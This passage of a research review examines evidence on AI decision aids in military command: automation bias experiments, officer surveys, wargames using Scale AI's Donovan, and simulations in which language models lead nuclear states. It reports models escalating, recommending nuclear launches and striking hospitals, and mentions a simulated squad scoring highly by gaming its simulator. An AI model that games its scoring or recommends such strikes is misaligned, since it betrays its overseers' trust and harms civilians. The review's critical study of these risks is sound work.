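This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. Whether it shows algorithm aversion depends on whether the strikes deserved approval. If the information was equally good from either source, participants trusted the software too little or the intelligence officers too much, and we cannot tell which from approval rates alone. The remedy also takes time to read, which a crew with seconds to decide does not have.

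In Australia, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly troops. The cadets controlled a remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried AI labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Their paper, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, reports that the labels made no significant difference.

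The cadets had room to improve, because in one set of clips they were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that in the clearer footage the cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle and 29% with the camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored the labels altogether. With only 81 cadets and 12 clips each, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

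Senior officers' opinions are similarly guarded. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in a large war against an equal opponent. Each officer rated nine profiles of an AI-enabled technology. Features such as precision, autonomy and the number of civilians killed varied at random between profiles, so that the effect of each on trust could be estimated.

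On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. The highest number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust to 0.47. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, but whether allies or adversaries had adopted the same technology made no difference. Lushenko wrote in an earlier article, *Trust but verify* (2024), that service members overall question the merits of teaming with machines. These averages show milder doubt, since most are a little above the neutral point of 0.5.

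An officer who reports moderate trust in a survey may still approve every recommendation when short of sleep in a crisis. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. The profiles also described technology in the field, with uses such as strikes and relaying communications, so they are only indirect evidence about software that advises on strategy, the article's main subject. The nine features that Lushenko varied did not include how long an officer would have to decide.

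### Time pressure

Few experiments seem to vary the deadline, although the case for decision aids depends on what people do as the time to decide shrinks. The experiments that come closest to doing so are from outside the armed forces.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. A timer ran for half the images, and the experts relied more on the AI when it was running. Time pressure also seemed to weaken confirmation bias, here the tendency to accept wrong advice because it matches one's own mistake, though the researchers had expected it to strengthen the bias. Perhaps people in a hurry spend less effort comparing the advice with their own opinion.

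*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Participants under time pressure relied more on the AI, but they got worse both at accepting its advice when it was right and at rejecting it when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy fell. This is more worrying than increased reliance alone, which is the right response if haste harms people's own judgement more than it harms the advice. If officers respond in the same way, shorter deadlines will make a decision aid more influential and its users less able to judge its advice.

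High stakes, by contrast, seem to slow people down. In the same research, people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) likewise found that people took longer over AI-supported diagnoses when more was at stake. Surveys that carry no danger may therefore understate how careful people would be with real lives, at least if they had time to be careful, which they would not have in a missile attack.

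Slower decisions are not always better, though. In *Raising the Stakes*, when the stakes were low, people who took longer to decide were more likely to keep a right answer despite wrong advice, but also more likely to reject right advice. The benefit largely disappeared when the stakes were higher. Hard cases may explain some of this, because they take longer and produce more mistakes.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to a military task. The researchers, one of whom works at a British defence laboratory, gave 17 people 2.5 seconds to decide whether an object below a simulated drone was a target. A coloured marker showed the verdict of an AI that was either fast and less accurate or slow and more accurate. When the AI was right, people were right 87% of the time with the fast version and 90% with the slow one. When it was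 wrong, their accuracy fell to 50% with the fast version and 61% with the slow one. The slow AI's delay may have let people form their own view first, but its higher accuracy may also have contributed to the difference. The experiment did not vary how long people had to decide.

None of these experiments gives officers the same advice under different deadlines. A good experiment would give them comparable problems with deadlines of ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes, and count both kinds of error at each deadline.

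### Two advisers and a delayed result

Commanders also make a series of decisions with advice from several sources, and may not learn for days whether they chose well. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) used a naval game with some of these features. Twenty-six video-game players each commanded a carrier group with five aircraft in games lasting up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many for attack. The player then had 30 seconds to decide while the game continued. A scoreboard showed the damage to each side, but it was hard to tell which of several earlier decisions had caused it.

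The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, because each aircraft lasted at most two minutes. The defensive AI tended to recommend launching several as soon as the enemy arrived, so the most useful correction after a bad game was to overrule it. Players often left their defence much as it was and delayed their attack instead, which had less effect on the score. Holding aircraft back probably feels safe after a defeat, even when it does not address the cause.

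Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. The players' behaviour fits that interpretation, but caution after a loss could also explain it. Players rated their trust in each AI after every game, but Parakh and Feigh have not yet analysed the ratings, so the experiment shows misdirected corrections more clearly than misplaced trust. The "best" strategy is only the one that scored highest in these games.

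Parakh and Feigh used poorly trained AI advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the harder games. Scores were generally higher in the easy games, so a player who judged the advisers by score would have tended to prefer the poorly trained ones. An army that first uses its software against a weak enemy could overrate it in the same way.

In the game, one person chooses alone, whereas in a headquarters several people might examine a plan and catch each other's errors. Such checking helps much less if the software has misled them all in the same way. Baker and colleagues combined their participants' separate answers into simulated groups of eight. When the slow AI was wrong, the groups still reached the right answer every time, but when the fast AI was wrong, they did so only 74% of the time, because too many members had made the same mistake. The members never spoke to each other,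 so a real staff might do better by arguing about the plan, or worse if everyone deferred to a senior officer who had already accepted the machine's advice.

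## Wargames with human players

Most experiments on machine advice test one person at a time, on problems with known answers. In a wargame, a group debates what to do in a fictional conflict, which usually changes in response to their decisions. This is much closer to how a military staff works, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

### What a wargame can show

Armed forces use some wargames to train people and others to answer questions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games produce evidence about human judgement, and that how and why players decide matters as much as what they decide. An observer may notice which intelligence reports a team ignores, or whether working in a group makes people more aggressive, and can ask the players about it afterwards. This is especially useful for nuclear crises, because there has never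 been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to study.

Games also turn up possibilities that nobody had thought of, because an opponent may do something unexpected. Yuna Wong, who designs wargames at the research institute RAND, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them.

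A game is much worse at showing how often something would happen. If a crisis has probability *p* of escalating, it will escalate in all of *n* independent games with probability

$$p^n$$

If researchers play one game and it escalates, they can rule out almost nothing, because this would happen one time in twenty even if the probability of escalation were only 0.05. If ten games out of ten escalate, the probability is probably above 0.74, since a lower value would produce ten in a row less than one time in twenty. But this estimate applies only to that scenario and that kind of player. Designers tend to choose scenarios that could escalate, and the players know that nobody will die.

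### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two games at the US Army War College in July 2025. On 18 July, a team in a course for theatre-level staff officers played a game set in the Pacific. The team had Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of experience in an earlier game, the organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked it for a plan.

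Donovan's plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into play, but even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team was slow to adjust and nearly lost. They attribute this to automation bias and to anchoring, the habit of staying close to the first number or proposal one sees.

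Wargames are good for revealing this kind of behavior. An experiment in which cadets identify aircraft could not show an officer defending a plan after the team had found its flaw. It is much less clear how much the machine contributed. Teams also cling to bad plans that a colonel proposed, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not describe a team that got the same flawed plan from a person. They fairly describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential".

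Delaying the team's access to Donovan did not prevent the anchoring. Wilcox and Metcalf still advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to an AI, and experiments in which people commit to an answer first give this advice some support. The commitment may be the important part, because a team that has discussed a problem for an hour but written nothing down has no plan of its own to compare with the AI's.

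The War College paper *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long game in May 2025 that exposed three weaknesses specific to Donovan, the AI product used in the game. Donovan guessed at calculations instead of performing them, reasoned poorly about geography, and could not recall earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory.

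The calculations are often simple. A column of 100 vehicles spaced 50 metres apart is about 5 km long. At 30 km/h, the first vehicle covers 120 km in four hours and the last arrives ten minutes later. An ordinary route-planning program gets this right every time, and a language model that can call one does not need to guess. Donovan did not improve after the May game because the Pentagon experiment that funded the licences could not fund further development. Checking a plan against available resources is also largely arithmetic, so the bad plan in July may have had the same cause.

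### Reasoning about the unprecedented

In the other game, on 1 July, Army strategists in their basic course had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither did Donovan or the final proposal. The lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular news topic.

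Wilcox and Metcalf argue more broadly from this that command requires abductive reasoning, by which they mean drawing inferences about problems that have no precedent. (Philosophers usually use the term to mean inferring the best explanation for what one has observed.) They argue that a generative model can only extend patterns in its training data, so its design inhibits novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances.

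Taiwan is a poor test of that argument because it is not an unprecedented problem. Analysts have written for years about Chinese cyberattacks and a crisis over Taiwan, and GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on much of their work. If someone had asked it which regional interests the policy neglected, it would probably have named Taiwan. The students missed Taiwan too, so the game does not show that people notice what the model overlooks. The more modest lesson is that a staff should not rely on an AI to raise a subject nobody has asked about.

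The general claim is also too strong, because a model that learns from existing texts can evidently produce something new. In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, with proofs and counterexamples that were not in their training data. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so it was already an old model by then, and two games with it are weak evidence of what its successors can do.

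The same ability may not carry over to war, because a campaign plan is harder to check than a mathematical answer. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand solves a mathematical problem. With 5,000 attempts and a perfect check, a system has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one solution, and the failures waste only computing time. Now suppose that the system is writing campaign plans, with the same success rate, and checks them with a simulation that wrongly approves 1% of bad plans. Of 5,000 plans, about five are good and about 50 are bad ones that pass, so only about one approved plan in eleven is good. The ratio could be worse in practice, because a program that searches hard enough will find the flaws in its simulator. AGAMOTTO's simulated squad, for instance, earned high scores without killing anyone.

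A staff can check the answers to some military problems, such as whether a supply schedule delivers enough fuel or a set of radars covers a coastline. AI may well find solutions to these that no officer would have considered. Nobody can check in the same way whether a blockade will make an enemy government negotiate, because the facts are incomplete, the enemy can change its mind, and there is no second attempt. A model could still suggest an unfamiliar possibility for officers to investigate, which is useful even if most of its suggestions are wrong.

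Wilcox and Metcalf doubt machines that depend on patterns, citing the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. If there is no pattern, a general's experience of past wars is also a weak guide to the next one. Wilcox and Metcalf credit people with creative and intuitive leaps, but neither game tested whether commanders' leaps are usually right.

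Their concern about anchoring is better justified because it does not depend on any of this. A better model could even make anchoring worse, since people tend to check reliable software less.

### When AI runs the game

AI advised the players at the War College, but it mostly acted as the umpire in an exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College on 12 November 2025. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, the organisers' account in Small Wars Journal, describes two groups of 16 officers planning a campaign to restore access to contested waters in the Indo-Pacific. Each turn, the officers entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet. A language-model agent then decided what happened and returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, fuel and intelligence.

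Officers using AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI managed one or two. Hauck (2026), in the Army's official account, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, calls this a fivefold increase. But Small Wars Journal reports nine as the combined total for both groups that used AI. If each group played four or five turns, the gain per group was between twofold and fivefold.

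The organisers also equate the nine turns with 900 conventional ones, since the agent ran each turn many times with different luck. This is misleading because rerunning a turn shows how much luck matters to one set of decisions but doesn't require the players to make new ones. It is also unclear how the agent did the reruns. The organisers list five components, including probability tables for missiles, but none is a combat simulator, so the agent may have written down a plausible spread of results without calculating one.

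An umpire's errors are harder to notice than an adviser's. If an adviser underestimates enemy missiles, the resulting plan should fail in the game and the players will learn why, but if the umpire makes the same mistake, the bad plan succeeds. The officers did catch this error in the umpire, and made the enemy more lethal. Earlier versions of the game with fewer safeguards had favoured the friendly side too much. A staff that used the same model to write a plan and to umpire it would be especially likely to miss errors, because the plan and the umpire's rulings would contain the same mistakes.

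The officers spent 60 to 90 seconds discussing and checking each result. Most people take about four minutes to read a thousand words, so the officers must have read the results beforehand, divided them up or skimmed them.

While umpiring the sixth turn, the agent usefully pointed out a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. Donovan, by contrast, never mentioned Taiwan. One likely reason is that the agent was already tracking fuel, whereas nothing in the strategists' scenario pointed to Taiwan. If so, such software would be better at spotting neglected numbers than neglected political questions.

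Panda and Reddie see the most promise in using AI for supporting work, such as writing scenarios, helping umpires and analysing notes, because people still make the decisions the game is meant to study. The Army War College is developing a game for its students in which language models create the scenarios, according to War Room (2026).

The Staff College exercise is decent evidence that AI lets officers practise more, but weak evidence that AI advice improves their decisions. Its organisers were also not neutral, since they want AI to become the default in the college's planning exercises. Even Scale AI, which makes Donovan, says in *Agentic Warfare* that military experiments with AI have produced promising pilots but "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing.

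### RAND's game of machine-speed escalation

Other wargames have given AI to both sides. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a game set in a future where China dominates East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries have autonomous systems. Wong, the lead author, says the researchers wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed.

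RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. RAND describes the report as exploratory and concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game's moves in order. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision aid, but this had little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.

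China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different after them.

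Little in this sequence seems to have depended on speed. The Americans would have found the AI's blockade just as puzzling at a slower pace. Destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed a minor step because nobody died, which encouraged China to go further. The decision to sink the submarine came after Japan and the United States had concluded that China's behaviour was unacceptable. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation emphasises unclear machine behaviour and the low psychological barrier to attacking uncrewed equipment, both of which could cause escalation even if everyone had plenty of time.

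The game also suggested a trade-off between limiting escalation and keeping the initiative. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, which was roughly the American and Japanese approach. China left more decisions to AI and put crews at risk. The American and Japanese side had to keep reacting, while China largely chose when to escalate. One game cannot separate the effect of these arrangements from that of the players' personalities. But RAND was asking whether such escalation can happen, and one game can show a plausible way for it to happen.

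### The CSIS experiment

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled test, two tabletop exercises that CSIS's Futures Lab ran in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised the fictional Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a rival, Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups with identical briefings, except that only one group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities.

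CSIS does not state how many players were in each group, but its first-round percentages imply about 39 answers from one group and 38 from the other. Each player made three choices, so there were about 13 players per group, or about 26 of the 29 players in total.

Purple followed a script and escalated in every round, whatever the players did. It began with a crisis, moved to limited missile strikes and then attacked across the region, hitting some of Green's early-warning radars.

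| Players' choice or estimate | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of response, round 1 | Several combined | Several combined | No |
| Force of response, round 1 | More of the mildest signals | More mid-range signals | No |
| Part of Purple's network to attack | Processing and decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Purple's expected reaction, round 2 | Limited conventional strikes | Limited conventional strikes | No |
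| Purple's expected reaction, round 3 | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| Military response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still non-nuclear | Yes |

CSIS's first main finding is that the level of AI capabilities had no observable effect on strategy. Players in both groups combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military measures, and looked for ways to calm the crisis. The second finding is that AI will change how nuclear-armed rivals fight, because each will selectively attack the networks of sensors, communications and software that the other uses to direct its forces. Intelligence about a rival's AI will be much more valuable, because each side will have to avoid blinding the other so badly that it sets off an automated nuclear response, like the one the Soviet Union built Perimeter to provide.

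The first finding is weaker than it sounds. If a quarter of one group and three-quarters of the other would favour a tough response, an experiment with 13 players in each would still miss that difference at least a quarter of the time. The players also discussed the crisis with their group, so one persuasive person could have swayed many of the answers. Larger games are possible. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, which tested how cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command affect a crisis, gathered data from 580 players in 115 teams between 2017 and 2020.

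The second finding rests mostly on what players said, because the groups' choices of target did not differ significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to slow its decisions and give people time to respond, but worried that attacks on data centres would also damage civilian power and telecommunications. In the other group, some feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse.

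The one significant result, the stronger response from players who did not know about Purple's AI, also needs some caution. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 26%. Still, the result is plausible and fits the players' explanation that they were using force to compensate for poor intelligence.

CSIS also argues that an AI warning system would be unlikely to mistake extra reconnaissance flights for the start of a war, because such flights are common and wars are rare. But a system that has learned that wars are rare may also fail to predict a real one.

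### Why the results differ

The two studies varied different things. In RAND's game, autonomous systems took part in the conflict and each side reacted to the other, so a confusing move could set off a chain of retaliation. In the CSIS games, AI was part of a briefing about a scripted rival. No algorithm acted during play and the players had time to talk, so machine-speed escalation could not have occurred, however likely it is in reality. CSIS's statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own" therefore goes well beyond its evidence.

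Both groups in the CSIS game faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about it, so CSIS also did not test how players respond to a rival without AI. It recommends adding groups whose rival has no AI, or more AI. The results are compatible, because experienced people may plan in much the same way whatever they know about a rival's software and still lose control of a crisis if the machines on each side start shooting.

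Purple and Green also had secure second-strike forces, which Horowitz expects to make states more patient. Players who expected to lose their missiles within the hour might have been less willing to use a round for diplomacy.

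## Wargames played by language models

Researchers also have language models play out crises themselves, usually as the governments on every side. They mostly want to learn a model's tendencies before a staff relies on its advice, and hardly anyone proposes putting a model in charge of a country. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly through how people think about escalation and risk. Models are also much cheaper than expert players and can play hundreds of games in a few hours.

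### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight invented states, all run by the same model, play through 14 simulated days. Each day a state could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, which ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of

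$$2^x - 4$$

A step towards peace therefore scores −2, posturing 4, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60.

All five models escalated early, and none significantly reduced its escalation score by the end, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%.

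The escalation score is a poor guide to danger because it rises with the number of actions as well as their violence. In the games that began peacefully, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama 2 averaged 4.4, although GPT-4 never used force and Llama 2 did in almost 3% of its actions. GPT-4 scored higher because its states took about three times as many actions, including a lot of posturing, which also raises the score.

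Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version of the wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B. The average escalation score fell by 57% when they added fewer than 50 words asking each simulated state to think privately about ways to de-escalate. It fell by 48% when they made the model's output less random, and by only 8% when they added a short summary of research on escalation.

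Elbaum and Panter go too far in concluding that calls to restrict language models are premature. A model that escalates less after a prompt about de-escalation is following instructions, and they did not measure whether the simulated states still achieved their aims. They chose Mistral as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the earlier models, but its escalation score before any changes was lower than GPT-4's. The result does show how much two sentences in a prompt can change what looks like a model's natural tendency.

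*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The experts worked in 48 teams and recommended actions to the President. In the second move, a new American AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same choices and had each model write out a discussion among six imaginary experts before deciding.

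GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts overstate the agreement, because with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the comparison would miss a difference of 15 percentage points more than half the time. The clearer differences were not all towards escalation. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon handle targeting.

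The simulated experts agreed with each other far too readily, and describing them in the prompt as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious weakness if they are to stand in for a staff, whose members are supposed to find fault with each other's plans.

GPT-4 looked more cautious than the human players in a December 2023 wargame held at George Mason University and based on a modified Hoover Institution scenario about Taiwan. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that a human security council threatened force and launched cyberattacks, while GPT-4, playing a parallel council, sought talks. GPT-4 ignored some questions, but it also suggested evacuation and humanitarian aid plans that the human players had not considered and said they might well have adopted.

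The people playing China attacked two Taiwanese island groups in the game against GPT-4 and backed down in the game against the human council. There was only one game against each, and the China players, all Americans, were not fully separated from the human council's discussions. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the least escalatory advice is the best, because caution can invite an attack.

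### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in seven kinds of simulated crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew.

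The table shows how often each model reached three nuclear thresholds. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an opponent's homeland. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
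| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats and alerts, which both sides made in 20 of the 21 games. Gemini started its one strategic war deliberately, while both of GPT-5.2's were accidents that happened after it had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear actions.

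Parts of the design push these numbers up. Accidents always made an action more extreme. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, which gave neither side much reason to settle. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so when Gemini wrote that its unpredictability was a tool, it was partly playing its assigned role.

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with deadlines. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, which included fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival. Those crises might have been more violent even without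 a deadline.

A deadline in this game is also very different from a short decision window. The deadline made defeat final and left the opponent no later turn to respond, but GPT-5.2 had no less time to work out its last move than its first. The result may be relevant to advice during an ultimatum, but it does not show how models or officers perform when they have to hurry.

The forecasts bear more directly on anticipatory command. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale. That average could hide a large error, since nine perfect forecasts and one miss of 850 points would give the same figure. A commander who relied on such forecasts would have done well until the turn that decided the game. In one deadline game, Claude was well ahead with a turn to spare and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign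 of weakness. It forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini noted that repeated bluffs might conceal a real strike, but still forecast a milder action than the one its opponent took.

### Games in which models backed away

A smaller experiment by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a different outcome. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

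League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come more from a game's objectives than from the models. Panda and Reddie blame the training texts, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Rivera and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2024. The two explanations are compatible, since an objective may determine whether a model tries to win, while the model's training determines which moves it associates with winning.

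League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled this. Their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves and had to think of nuclear options themselves, rather than seeing them on a menu every turn. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying both the source of the goals and the form of the moves. This experiment would be cheap and would resolve much of the disagreement.

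The third version is the most relevant to military users, because a staff that asks for a course of action will nearly always give the model an objective from the commander's intent. Elbaum and Panter's result suggests that the staff should also state what it wants to avoid, but this can go wrong. When Lamparth and colleagues added the President's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. Protecting American lives was the first of the three priorities and avoiding escalation was the last, so the model may have been following their order.

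### The same question asked again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that language models give outside a wargame. Eight models recommended what a named state should do in 151 scenarios, with variations, and answered every prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers.

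GPT-5.2 was one of the eight, which makes its behaviour in Payne's deadline games look all the stranger. A long game does offer more chances to use a weapon than a single question. But even a 2% chance on every turn would lead to nuclear use in only about a fifth of 11-turn games, the average length of those with deadlines:

$$1 - 0.98^{11} \approx 0.20$$

GPT-5.2 did so in all eight. The scenarios, the opponent's moves and how the game declared a winner must account for much of the difference.

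Models also gave varying answers to the same question. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Agreement this low can occur even when a model is fairly consistent, since one that gives its most frequent answer 85% of the time will give five identical answers only about 44% of the time. Even so, two headquarters could ask the same question and receive very different advice. Asking several times and showing the commander all the answers would at least make the disagreement visible.

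The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. It may also come from stereotypes in the training data. An American staff using a model to forecast North Korean behaviour could not easily tell which.

Jensen and colleagues tested whether their list of answer options affected the results by repeating a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, where they always proposed conditional cooperation instead. Across all topics, 12 of the models' own proposals differed from their usual answers, and eight of these were more restrained or cooperative. The sample is small, but the results support League and Dawson's suspicion that the options offered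 affect models' answers.

The prompt's language can matter even more. In Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a state with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest with a state that had none. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and that the opponent could not retaliate, and it left out civilians altogether. Touchent ran each version 30 times in four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch this often:

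| State's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so subtle differences in wording might have contributed. To check, Touchent kept the English prompt for the state that was winning easily and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet recommended a launch 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% of the time when reasoning in Japanese. Without the instruction to reason in English, the rate was 40%, so adding that routine-looking instruction had about as large an effect as changing the language.

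Using Japanese does not stop every model from launching. Five of the nine models nearly always launched in every language. When the sides were level, Claude Opus never launched in English but launched 30% of the time in Portuguese. An American and a Japanese officer working on the same alliance plan could therefore get different recommendations from the same software.

Nothing in Touchent's game counted against a launch, so recommending one was the right answer to the question as posed. But a good staff officer would still have mentioned the civilians. Sonnet often mentioned them unprompted in Japanese, and less often in English.

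### Strikes on civilians

Legal advice raises similar problems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the game by Rivera and colleagues to an air war among six states and ran it 90 times with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Five of the 30 available actions broke the laws of war by striking purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. At least one such strike occurred in about a sixth of Gemini's games, a third of GPT-4o's and two-thirds of Llama's.

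The models chose to strike civilian targets less often than these rates might suggest. Six states taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make up to 252 choices per game. Choosing at random from the menu would produce about 42 strikes on civilian targets per game, whereas Llama averaged 3.5 and Gemini 0.9. The strikes were clustered, with about five in each game that had any. One forbidden strike may have led to others, through retaliation or because it stayed in the record that the model read before its next turn. Estimated civilian casualties per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

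Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human group for comparison. An officer would easily notice a proposal to bomb something labelled "Civilian Hospital". Real targeting staffs are more likely to be misled by a hospital that software has mislabelled as a command post, and the game had no such errors.

### Leaders and advisers

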